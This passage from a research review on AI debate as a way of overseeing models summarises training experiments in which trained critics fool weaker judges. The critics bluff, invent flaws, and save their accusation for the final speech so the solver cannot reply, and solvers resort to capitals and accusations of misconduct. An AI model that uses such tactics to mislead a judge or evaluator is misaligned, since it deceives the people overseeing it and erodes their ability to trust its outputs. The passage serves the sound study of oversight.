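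Each of these tests also used debaters at a single skill level. The skill prediction is about what happens as both sides improve, and a single win rate can't show that.

### When both sides get better

Training experiments do change the debaters' skill. In the most recent ones, the closest thing to a dishonest debater is a critic attacking a correct solution. Kenton and colleagues made the judge easier for such a critic to fool. They turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its answers to fewer than 50 words, so that it would struggle to solve the mathematics problems itself. Against this judge, the critic learned to win mainly by bluffing.

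The researchers then let the solver reply to the critic. With the reply, the weakened judge was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the solver became almost as accurate as it had with the normal judge and no reply. The solver also learned to use capital letters and accuse the critic of misconduct, but the judge focused more on the mathematics than before.

The same extra turn did not help the normal judge. This may help explain why Elasky et al. and Arnesen et al. found no measurable benefit from rebuttals. A judge may not need an opponent to expose a false claim if they can check it themselves, but without that ability they are easily swayed by whoever speaks last.

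A best-of-N experiment by Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment showed a similar pattern without training. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 problems, then selected the ones that a weaker judge found most convincing. On programming problems, stronger selection made the chosen solutions more convincing but less often correct. Adding a critic removed this effect, and letting the solver reply to the critic raised accuracy further. On formal mathematical proofs, however, the reply lowered accuracy. The critics also had no private reasoning, so they often listed several imaginary flaws before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them. This weak play by the side telling the truth makes debate look worse than it should.

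In the Qwen3 training experiment on mathematics, the critic became too skilled for the judge. It spoke once before the solver's reply and once after, and it learned to say at first that a solution appeared correct, then call it wrong in its final speech, when the solver could no longer answer. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions as training went on. A stronger judge also did this, but more slowly and less often. These results count against the skill prediction, although the critic owed part of its success to having the last word. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably end in the critic exploiting the judge unless developers restrict the players, as they did with word limits.

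Even so, the Qwen3 solver became more accurate while the judge was getting worse. Kenton and colleagues saw something similar when they told both players to mislead the weakened judge. The critic often fooled it, but the solver's peak accuracy was about the same as without those instructions. The solver can still improve because training depends on the difference in reward between right and wrong solutions. If a judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones, it rejects most correct solutions, but the solver still gets three times as much reward on average for being right. A dishonest critic does the most damage to training when its attacks work better on correct solutions than on incorrect ones.
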